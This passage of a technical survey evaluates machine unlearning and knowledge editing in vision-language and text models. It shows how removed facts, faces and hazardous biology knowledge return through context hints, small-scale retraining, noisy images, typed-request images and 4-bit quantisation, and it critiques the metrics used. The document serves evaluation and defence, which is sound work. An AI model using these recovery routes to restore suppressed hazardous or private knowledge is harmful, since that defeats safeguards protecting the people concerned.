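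Torvander's home town would make a fairer test item because a photograph of her does not show where she grew up. Sweden has 290 municipalities, so someone who knew only that she was Swedish would still include the right one in 20 random picks about 7% of the time. If a test on such facts recovered only 3.6%, the method would have made the correct answers harder to recover than by random guessing. Their unusually low rank could itself be a sign that someone had tried to delete them.

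These objections apply more to the absolute percentages than to the comparison between goals, since every goal was tested on the same items with the same number of guesses. Lucky guessing cannot explain the gap between 93.0% for refusals and 13.3% for removal from internal states.

### Faces that a model no longer names

In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 13 unlearning methods on the face recognition of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They chose ten male public figures whom the model usually recognised. Each method had to make the model forget three of them (Alex Ferguson, Chris Christie and George Osborne) but still recognise the other seven. They had 500 pictures of each man and used a fifth of them for testing.

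The forgetting score for open questions is the percentage of replies that do not name the man in the picture. For questions that ask whether the picture shows him, it is the percentage of replies other than yes. The retention score is the percentage of kept faces for which the model gives the name or says yes. In the context test, the open question follows a sentence about the man's profession or public role. Each table cell shows forgetting first, then retention.

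| Method | Open question | Yes/no question | Open question with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 / 81.1 | 2.0 / 99.1 | 10.3 / 95.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.1 | 100.0 / 0.4 |
| SimNPO | 99.7 / 0.9 | 15.3 / 46.6 | 99.3 / 1.3 |
| RMU | 54.0 / 40.6 | 23.3 / 94.3 | 20.7 / 79.9 |
| RAZOR | 94.0 / 40.3 | 7.0 / 95.0 | 85.0 / 65.6 |
| SLUG | 95.7 / 21.3 | 11.3 / 95.0 | 67.3 / 57.9 |
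| MMUnlearner | 100.0 / 86.9 | 59.0 / 99.3 | 100.0 / 96.7 |
| HFRU | 99.7 / 99.1 | 96.0 / 99.4 | 99.7 / 99.9 |

The results for SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't use the original model's probabilities, depended heavily on the form of the question. Its forgetting score was 99.67 on open questions but 15.33 on yes/no questions. The model trained with it could also name only 0.86% of the faces it was meant to remember, so it had stopped naming almost everyone, not just the three people it was meant to forget.

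The yes/no scores have their own weakness, because Lin and colleagues always asked about the man who was actually in the picture. A model that says yes to everything therefore appears to recognise every face, and one that never says yes appears to have forgotten them all. Vo and colleagues' recognition test avoids this by also asking about wrong names. Without that check, a low forgetting score may partly reflect a tendency to say yes.

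A contextual hint seems to undo some of the forgetting, but it also helps the original model, which named the three targets in 77% of pictures without the hint and 90% with it. RAZOR, which edits selected layers, gained 9 points from the hint, less than the original model's 12. The hint's ordinary benefit could explain this gain, though Lin and colleagues count it as a successful attack. RMU gained 33 points and SLUG, which changes one layer in a single step, gained 28, and these gains are too large to explain this way. But models edited with either method also named far more of the kept faces with the hint, so it probably overcame a general loss of the ability to name people rather than a specific deletion.

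The experiment has no control model that never learned these faces. Such a model might still output "Alex Ferguson" when the prompt describes the person in the picture as a veteran football coach.

HFRU did best, with a yes/no forgetting score of 96.0 and almost no loss on the kept faces. It trains only the image encoder, first with wrong names for the targets and then with rewards for replies that avoid the name but still describe the person sensibly. Lin and colleagues argue that changing how the model processes images goes deeper than making certain words unlikely, and the contrast with SimNPO supports them. However, the same five researchers developed HFRU, and the test follows the procedure they had used to evaluate it. RAZOR, which they also class as an image-encoder method, scored only 7.0 on yes/no questions, so training the image encoder is not enough by itself.

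### How an old answer comes back

Context can also bring back an answer that an edit has replaced. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when certain text precedes the question. They tested seven editing methods on three text-only models, adding an encyclopedia summary about the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question that mentioned the old fact.

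AlphaEdit's edits to Llama 3 all worked on their own prompts, but the old answer returned in 72.5% of cases after the encyclopedia summary. Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which edits by ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already reverted, so this figure doesn't estimate how often edits fail in general. It does show that edits can have a perfect reliability score and still revert often.

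Xie and colleagues traced how the old answer returns by running the edited model with and without the added text, then copying the state of one token at one layer from the run with the text into the run without it. Copying the state of the last token in the subject's name had an effect in early layers, and mainly made the new answer less probable. Copying the state of the last token in the prompt had an effect in later layers, where the old answer became more probable than the new one.

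The logit lens then showed that the MLPs lowered the old answer's probability at the end of the prompt, but the attention parts of certain later layers raised it. This fits how ROME and related methods work, since they change MLP matrices but leave attention heads, the separate units within each attention part, unchanged. Even if the edited MLP supplies the new answer at the subject's name, an unedited head in a later layer can still bring the old answer to the end of the prompt.

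Switching off the heads that carried most of the old answer only partly suppressed it. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, the old answer's average probability fell from 57% to 36%, while the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. The old answer was still more likely, so either other parts of the network contribute to it or the method missed some of the heads involved.

The heads may have copied some of the returning answers from the prompt instead of retrieving them from the model's memory, since all three kinds of added text contain the old answer and attention heads can copy earlier words. A smaller experiment on unlearning is less open to this objection. Xie and colleagues used gradient ascent to make a small Llama model refuse questions, then searched automatically for added text, which need not contain the answer, that made the model answer again. In the 50 cases they collected, some later heads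 again carried the original answer, and removing the components most responsible lowered its probability from 54% to 29%.

The finding matters more for corrections than for privacy, because a user who asks whether Torvander isn't a cellist might bring back the old answer by accident, while someone who doesn't already know about Ystad cannot put it in the prompt. No one has tested whether VLMs behave the same way, but there is reason to expect it, since MultEdit, the VLM editor modelled on ROME, also changes an MLP and leaves the attention heads unchanged.

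### How little training brings the names back

Lin and colleagues tested relearning by training each unlearned model on some of the pictures of the three targets, using the original model's replies as the right answers. One percent of the data is about a dozen pictures. The table gives forgetting scores on open questions, and its last two columns show retention.

| Method | Before | 1% of the data | 10% | 25% | Retention before | Retention at 1% |
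|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | 95.7 | 13.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 21.3 | 82.0 |
| RAZOR | 94.0 | 21.7 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 40.3 | 82.7 |
| HFRU | 99.7 | 84.3 | 92.0 | 3.3 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| MMUnlearner | 100.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 54.7 | 86.9 | 85.9 |
| NPO | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 4.7 | 1.7 |

Training on a dozen pictures reversed SLUG's unlearning almost completely, lowering its forgetting score from 95.67 to 13.00. It also raised the share of kept faces that the model could name from 21.3% to 82.0%, about the original model's level, even though none of those faces appeared in the training pictures. The training must therefore have restored an ability that SLUG had blocked, at least for the kept faces. The same is probably true of the three target faces, but without a control model, the test cannot rule out that the model learned them from scratch.

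With 25% of the data, or about 300 pictures, HFRU named the targets in 97% of the test pictures, well above the original model's 77%, while its retention fell to 47.0%. New learning becomes a serious possibility with this much data, because a network that had never seen these three men could plausibly learn to name them from 300 labelled pictures.

HFRU looks less secure on yes/no questions. Relearning with a dozen pictures lowered its forgetting score on these questions from 96.0 to 38.7, although most of its replies to open questions still left out the names. MMUnlearner's score on yes/no questions fell from 59.0 to 25.0, despite its nearly perfect score on open questions. A relearning test with only open questions would have overrated both methods.

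Lin and colleagues also trained the models on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches from PACS, a dataset unrelated to the ten men. They conclude that this restored no forgotten names and mainly harmed retention. Their complete results contradict the first part of that conclusion for the smallest amount of training, 200 pictures. RMU's forgetting score on reworded open questions dropped from 98.0 to 22.3, close to the original model's 17.0, and the share of kept faces it could name rose from 4.1% to 94.7%. UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions with the target words made less likely, fell from 99.7 to 72.7 on the original open question. HFRU's yes/no score fell from 96.0 to 47.7.

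More unrelated training hid this effect. With 600 pictures, most models had almost stopped answering yes about anyone, including the kept faces, which gave them high forgetting scores. With 1,000, several had a retention score of exactly 14.29 on open questions, or one seventh, which is what a model would get by giving the same kept man's name for every picture.

Ordinary fine-tuning for a new task might therefore unintentionally restore some names. In UnLOK-VQA, unrelated training also made more answers recoverable.

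### When resistance is only damage

NPO's forgetting score in the table above did not change, even with a quarter of the data. But the model had also lost nearly all ability to name the kept faces, which suggests that the score was stable because NPO had damaged the model's ability to name faces in general.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) examine this problem in text-only models in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They applied unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge, then trained each model for five rounds on 50 documents from the forget set. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly. The original model scored 69.8 on biology and 65.7 on general questions, and guessing gives about 25.

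| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | General after unlearning | General after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 64.7 | 64.6 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9 | 68.7 | 61.4 | 64.6 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 26.8 | 28.7 |
| Gradient difference | 24.7 | 27.2 | 24.0 | 25.7 |

Retraining on fifty documents reversed almost all of RMU's forgetting. Those documents can hardly have taught the model the answers to a test of 1,273 biology questions, so most of this knowledge must have survived the unlearning. The model unlearned with gradient ascent didn't regain the biology, because the unlearning had damaged it so broadly that it was already close to guessing on general questions.

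TRIAGE, their evaluation method, looks for such damage inside the model. For a set of texts C, it estimates how sensitive the model's loss L is to each weight θᵢ by

Fᵢ(C) = average over x in C of (∂L(x)/∂θᵢ)².

It compares the original model's list of sensitivities, F, with the unlearned model's, F′, by calculating ‖F − F′‖/‖F‖ separately for the forget set, related material that the model should keep, and general text. RMU changed the sensitivities by 7.1% on the forget set, 6.0% on related material and only 0.2% on general text. Gradient ascent changed them by 4.2% on the forget set, 6.9% on related material and 15.3% on general text.

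A large change on the forget set does not show that the knowledge is gone. Among the 11 models that Ataee and Triantafillou retrained, those that had changed more on the forget set tended to recover more (rank correlation 0.65). Part of this correlation follows by construction, because methods that hardly changed the model had removed nothing that could be recovered.

A badly damaged model can still contain much of what it was supposed to forget. In Zephyr-7B, another text-only model, gradient ascent also reduced general accuracy to 26.3%, which is close to guessing. Relearning still raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by an average of 16.5 points.

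VLMs are also harder to test because damage can be serious but narrow. After unlearning with SimNPO, the model in Lin and colleagues' experiment could name almost nobody, yet it averaged 58.8 on four general picture benchmarks, compared with 59.9 for the original model. Only pictures of people it was supposed to still recognize revealed the damage. Visual knowledge distillation also resisted relearning but kept its accuracy on pictures of other people, so damage on the scale of SimNPO's does not explain its resistance.

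## Testing under small changes to images and weights

An unlearned model can output information it was meant to forget after much smaller changes than a new photograph or further training. Adding faint, invisible noise to an image or rounding the model's weights to save memory may be enough. Most research on such noise concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, and most research on rounding concerns text-only models.

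### The residual-knowledge ratio

Hsu and colleagues report that an unlearned image classifier can match the retrained reference on a forgotten picture and still recognise slightly altered copies that the reference gets wrong. They measure this with a ratio. Let x be the forgotten picture, y its correct label, and x′ a copy altered at random by no more than a chosen amount, τ. With m for the unlearned model and a for the retrained reference, the residual-knowledge ratio is

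r = Pr[m(x′) = y] / Pr[a(x′) = y].

To estimate it, the researchers make 100 altered copies of the picture and give them to both models. If the unlearned model names 12 correctly and the reference names 8, the ratio is 12/8 = 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model retains some trace of the picture. A ratio below 1 means it recognises the copies less often than a model that never trained on the picture. Hsu and colleagues consider this more tolerable, though it still differs from the result of retraining.

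The ratio is unreliable when the reference model names few copies. If the unlearned model names three of 100 copies and the reference model names one, the ratio is 3, although the difference is only two copies. If the reference model names none, the ratio is undefined. Averaging over the forget set doesn't solve this. Nine pictures with a ratio of 0.9 and one with a ratio of 6 average 1.41, which suggests retained knowledge even though the unlearned model recognises nine of the ten pictures less often than the reference model does.

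A ratio of 1 also doesn't prove that the two models are the same. Each might name eight copies correctly, but a different eight, so they would disagree on at least 16. Hsu and colleagues write that a ratio of 1 can occur only if the models are identical, but their own inequality allows them to differ. If p is the share of copies that the reference names correctly, the inequality places the rate of disagreement between rp(1 − p) and 1 − rp². For r = 1 and p = 0.08, the range is 7% to 99%. Identical models never disagree, so the lower limit can't be right for them. It appears because the proof multiplies the two models' probabilities, as if their answers to the same copy were independent.

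### What the measurements show

Hsu and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in ten classes, and on small CIFAR-5, a reduced version with 200 training pictures in each of five classes. They unlearned half of the aeroplane pictures, 2,000 in CIFAR-10 and 100 in small CIFAR-5. They then added random noise of size 0.013 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about three of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file.

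At this noise level, 8.5% of the forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures had a ratio above 1 after unlearning with noisy gradient descent (NGD), which continues training on the retain set and adds random noise to each step. In small CIFAR-5, the share was 11% after unlearning with NTK, which treats the network as approximately linear and calculates the change to the weights directly. With noise of 0.031, the shares were 7% for CIFAR-10 and 48% for small CIFAR-5.

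Part of the 11% may have little to do with noise. On the unaltered pictures, the NTK model classified 93 of the 100 forgotten aeroplanes correctly and the reference 87, so the NTK model must have recognised at least six that the reference missed. Yet the published share of pictures with a ratio above 1 is zero when there is no noise. Most likely, these pictures have a denominator of zero and are left out of the count. If the reference then classified one or two noisy copies correctly, the same pictures would enter the count with very high ratios.

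The CIFAR-10 results look different when all the copies are counted. The table gives the percentage of copies that each model classified correctly and the percentage on which its answer differed from the reference.

| Model | Named, no noise | Named, noise 0.013 | Named, noise 0.031 | Disagreed, no noise | Disagreed, noise 0.013 | Disagreed, noise 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 100 | 99 | 83 | 10 | 15 | 26 |
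| Retrained reference | 90 | 85 | 73 | – | – | – |
| NGD | 86 | 50 | 9 | 18 | 49 | 80 |
| RURK | 89 | 77 | 38 | 15 | 24 | 53 |

With noise of 0.013, the NGD model identified only half of the copies, while the reference model identified 85%. The 8.5% of pictures with a ratio above 1 are therefore exceptions in a model that mostly recognises too little. An attacker might still exploit them, but they don't show that the model as a whole retains information about the aeroplanes.

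The ratio does respond to real retention. It is above 1 for the model before unlearning, and it stays high after a method that only trains further on the retain set. The study lacks a comparison between two separately retrained models. Hsu and colleagues instead compare the reference with itself, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. Two retrained models would also disagree on some copies, and for some pictures one would recognise more copies than the other. Without knowing how often that happens, one can't say how much of the 8.5% or the 11% reflects retained information.

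### Is the disagreement inevitable?

Hsu and colleagues also offer a proof that disagreement near an input is unavoidable when the input has many dimensions. The argument runs as follows:

1. Treat every possible input as a point on a sphere in d dimensions, where d is the number of pixel values.
2. Assume that the unlearned model and the reference agree on at most half of the sphere's surface.
3. In many dimensions, nearly every point lies close to any region that covers half of the sphere. The points within a distance τ of such a region cover at least 1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)τ²/2) of the surface.
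4. Nearly every input is therefore either one on which the models disagree or very close to one.

A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values. The formula in step 3 gives 84% of the surface for τ = 0.03 and almost all of it for τ = 0.1.

The proposition then adds the assumption that the models are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, the certificate described in the section on what counts as success. It concludes that there is disagreement at or near the input with probability at least

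[2δ/(1 − e^(−ε))] · {1 − O[√(π/8) · exp(−2ε − (d − 1)τ²/2)]}.

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the factor in front is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, so even if every step were sound, the guarantee would amount to about three cases in 100,000. This is far weaker than the assumption in step 2 that a randomly chosen input has at least an even chance of producing disagreement.

That assumption is also doubtful. Hsu and colleagues say it is easy to satisfy when there are more than two classes, but they don't measure whether it holds. The NGD model and the reference agreed on 82% of the unaltered forget pictures. Most points on the sphere look like random static rather than photographs, so agreement over the whole sphere could be higher or lower.

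The factor in front has a further problem, because the proof of the proposition treats a maximum probability as a minimum. A lemma in the paper shows that an exceptional event, in which the probabilities of the two kinds of model differ by more than a factor of e^(2ε), happens with probability at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)). But two identical distributions satisfy the certificate for any ε and δ, and for them the exceptional event never happens. The same reversal affects the paper's claim that the certificate weakens from e^ε to e^(2ε) for alterations designed against one particular model, since the certificate permits such exceptions but does not guarantee that any exist.

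The measurements are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem. They show that pictures with a ratio above 1 occur under particular methods and noise levels, but not that such pictures are inevitable.

### Training against altered copies

Hsu and colleagues propose a remedy, RURK (robust unlearning against residual knowledge). It fine-tunes the original model to minimise

L(R) − λK(F).

L(R) is the average loss on the retain set. K(F) is the average loss on altered copies of forget pictures that the model still recognises, and λ sets the weight of K(F). Because K(F) is subtracted, training makes the model worse at recognising those copies. By contrast, ASAM, described in the section on checking edits, trains an edit to hold for altered inputs.

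RURK lowers only the numerator of the ratio, so it needs no retrained reference but also provides no way to determine when the numerator is low enough.

The version the researchers tested is simpler than the formula. It draws one noisy copy of each forget picture, without checking whether the model recognises it, and adds a separate term for the unaltered picture. On CIFAR-10, the noisy copies have a weight of 0.00045 and the unaltered pictures a weight of 0.03, so it is hard to say how much the noisy copies contribute.

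RURK did well by conventional measures. Hsu and colleagues averaged each model's distance from the reference over four scores: accuracy on the retain set, the forget set and new pictures, and resistance to an attack that guesses which pictures were in the training data. On CIFAR-10, RURK's average distance was 2.65 percentage points, followed by 2.71 for NegGrad+, a form of gradient difference. The methods differed much more in how quickly the model relearned the forget set. NegGrad+ took one round of training and the reference took about 17, while RURK had not relearned it after 30. On ImageNet-100, a larger collection, RURK again had the smallest average distance from the reference, at 5.3 points.

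RURK also keeps the ratio near 1 for very faint noise but overshoots with stronger noise. At a noise level of 0.031, it named 38% of the CIFAR-10 copies, while the reference named 73%, and it disagreed with the reference twice as often as the original model did. On small CIFAR-5, it disagreed with the reference less often than the original model did at every noise level.

In small CIFAR-5, training against larger alterations by raising τ from 0.03 to 0.1 also reduced accuracy on new pictures from 94% to 88%. The model then missed 30% of the forgotten pictures, compared with 8% for the reference. Larger alterations would also weaken any certificate, because proofs for noisy training methods require the loss to change smoothly as the weights change. A larger τ makes the loss less smooth, which raises the ε in the guarantee. However, the tested version of RURK had no such certificate because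 it adds no noise to its training steps.

### Altered pictures in vision-language models

All of these results come from classifiers, and Hsu and colleagues leave generative models to future work. A developer could run a similar test on a VLM by making 100 faintly noisy copies of Torvander's photograph, asking where she grew up for each copy, and counting how often the model answers "Ystad". The denominator is harder to obtain because it requires a retrained reference model, which is practical for the invented people in FIUBench or CLEAR but not for a real violinist.

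Even with a reference, the ratio would suit private facts poorly because its denominator would be close to zero. The retrained classifier still recognises most of the forgotten aeroplanes because it has learned from other aeroplanes, but a VLM that never learned a person's home town would almost never name it from a portrait. The difference between the two rates would be more informative. Without a reference, the developer can at least check whether noise raises the rate. If the model never names Ystad when shown the original photograph but names it for 10 of the 100 noisy copies, the unlearning was tied too closely to one set of pixels.

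UnLOK-VQA, the benchmark for recovering deleted facts, includes a noisy version of each picture. Checking only the final answers can still miss a leak if the VLM writes out its reasoning first, because it may mention Ystad there and leave it out of the answer. The developer therefore has to search the reasoning too. *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) introduces VKCR, a method for such models. It aims to stop a chosen picture from leading the model to a fact, though the model may still give that fact when asked about the subject by name. VKCR finds the first point in the reasoning where the fact or an unsupported substitute appears, then trains the model to avoid that continuation and prefer one based on what the picture shows.

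VKCR substantially reduced how often the model produced the fact when shown the chosen pictures, including when the task took a different form. This is encouraging for people who fear that strangers will identify them from a snapshot, but it doesn't show that the fact was deleted, because VKCR is designed to keep the fact available through text.

Writing a request in an image changes nearly every pixel but keeps the meaning. Balaji and colleagues applied unlearning to VLMs using text, but such images still drew harmful answers. To find out why the unlearning was fragile, they compared the models' internal states before and after it. In LLaVA, unlearning had cut the success rate of an earlier set of written-request images from 86% to 1%, but had barely changed the internal states for harmful images (a similarity of 0.95 out of 1). They infer that the training moved the boundary between answering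 and refusing without changing how the model represents the images.

That may well be true of LLaVA, but it doesn't explain the differences between the models. LLaVA had the lowest share of flagged answers of the three models on the new images. Internal states that hardly change may be a sign of suppression, but in this small comparison they did not predict which model was easiest to bypass.

### Rounding can bring knowledge back

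Developers and users often compress a model through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. A 4-bit format rounds each weight to the nearest of only 16 values. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that quantisation can undo unlearning in text-only models. The study used MUSE, a benchmark in which models forget either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. When the unlearning methods also protected other knowledge, the models retained an average of 21% of what they should have forgotten, which rose to 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

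The table shows how closely the models could continue passages from the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained reference | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO with training on the retain set | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
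| NPO with predictions held steady on the retain set | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Gradient ascent appears to resist quantisation, but the model it produced also scored zero on questions about material it should have kept. The reference model's score barely changed, so 4-bit rounding does not in itself help models recite the novels. GPTQ and AWQ, two more advanced rounding methods, gave similar results on the news articles.

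Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by the small size of the changes that unlearning makes. Benchmarks typically use learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or less for unlearning, a tenth or less of the usual rate in ordinary training, so as not to damage the model. With N bits, the gap between neighbouring values is

Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group. If this is 200, as in their example, the gap is 25 with 4 bits and about 1.56 with 8. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 30 to 33. With 4 bits, both numbers round to 25 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so most of the change remains.

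The paper's claim that a change must be larger than the gap to survive rounding is too strict. A weight that moves from 37 to 38 crosses the midpoint between 25 and 50, so its rounded value jumps by 25. If weights are spread evenly, a change of 3 crosses a midpoint 12% of the time. *QUAIL* (2026) states more carefully that a change smaller than half the gap has a significant probability of disappearing. Rounding therefore discards most of the small changes and exaggerates a few, which destroys the coordinated adjustment that suppressed the knowledge.

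### Unlearning that survives rounding

The obvious remedy is to make larger changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues propose SURE, which uses a higher learning rate but updates only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the forget set. Combined with NPO and training on the retain set, SURE lowered the 4-bit model's score for continuing the novels from 66.0 to 0.0. The score for material the model should keep also fell, from 53.2 to 43.2. With gradient difference, SURE reduced the model's score on general factual questions from 6.7 to 0, even before quantisation.

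*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) confirms that 4-bit quantisation causes the most severe losses when unlearning trains all of Llama 2's weights, and proposes low-rank updates instead. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) attributes the weakness to the shape of the loss, which changes so sharply in some directions specific to the forget set that slight rounding errors bring the knowledge back. Its method favours flatter solutions, where these errors have less effect. On MUSE, its forgetting held up substantially better at a similar level of usefulness.

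Some newer methods lose little under quantisation. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) is especially informative because it also quantises the retrained reference. After 4-bit quantisation, its unlearned model's score on questions about the forgotten news articles rose by 9.4 points to 28.8. Quantisation evidently restored some of what had been suppressed, but the reference, which never trained on those articles, scored 35.4 at the same precision. In the test of continuing the novels, the unlearned model scored 0.9 and the reference 14.0, so the method suppressed more there than retraining would have removed.

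*KUDA* (2026), whose method alters the model's internal representations, found no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit quantisation made the models somewhat less useful. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), 8-bit quantisation raised accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge only from 24.4% to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. However, 8-bit quantisation is a mild test, as it also did little harm in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. These results suggest that quantisation defeats some unlearning methods but not others, so a forgetting score measured at full precision is poor evidence about a compressed model.

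### Edits in compressed and retrained models

Quantisation can weaken corrections as well. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, made batches of 50 edits to the text-only Llama 3 with MEMIT, LoRA or fine-tuning, and compressed the model before or after editing. The edits worked less well as compression increased, with the steepest losses between 4 and 2 bits. Editing first worked better with GPTQ, while compressing first worked better with AWQ. A correction that arrives after a compressed model has been released may therefore work differently from the same edit made before compression.

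*CACHE-UK* (2026), a study of text-only models for finance, argues that rounding wipes out any rank-one edit whose largest entry is smaller than the gap between values. By the arithmetic above, this claim is also too strict. In its experiments on 4-bit models, the standard editors succeeded on nearly all of the prompts used to make the edits, but the edits carried over to only 12% to 22% of reworded questions. Someone who checked only the original question about Torvander's instrument would therefore conclude that the correction had worked.

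Later training changes the weights too, and edited facts seem to survive it less well than facts from a model's original training. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this is because an edit sits mainly in one layer and often depends on one phrasing, while the model learned its other facts from many different texts and stores them across several layers. It recommends freezing the edited layer during later training. But Cheng, Youssef and colleagues found that training only the other layers removed more edits than training all of them, so the safest choice may depend on the model and the editing method.

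There is much less evidence on quantised VLMs. Balaji and colleagues loaded their three VLMs in a 4-bit format, then carried out the unlearning by training separate LoRA adapters, which the rounding did not affect. Their results show that unlearning can change the behaviour of a 4-bit VLM, but not what would happen if someone merged the adapters into the weights and rounded the result.

The effect in a VLM should also depend on which part the developer changed. If unlearning altered only the image encoder or the projector, and compression rounds only the language model, the altered weights are not rounded. If unlearning altered the language model, the risk is the same as in a text-only model. Torvander's developer would therefore need to repeat the tests on every compressed version, with her photograph and with her name. If the company publishes the weights, those tests should include the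 common 4-bit formats, because users can make such versions themselves.
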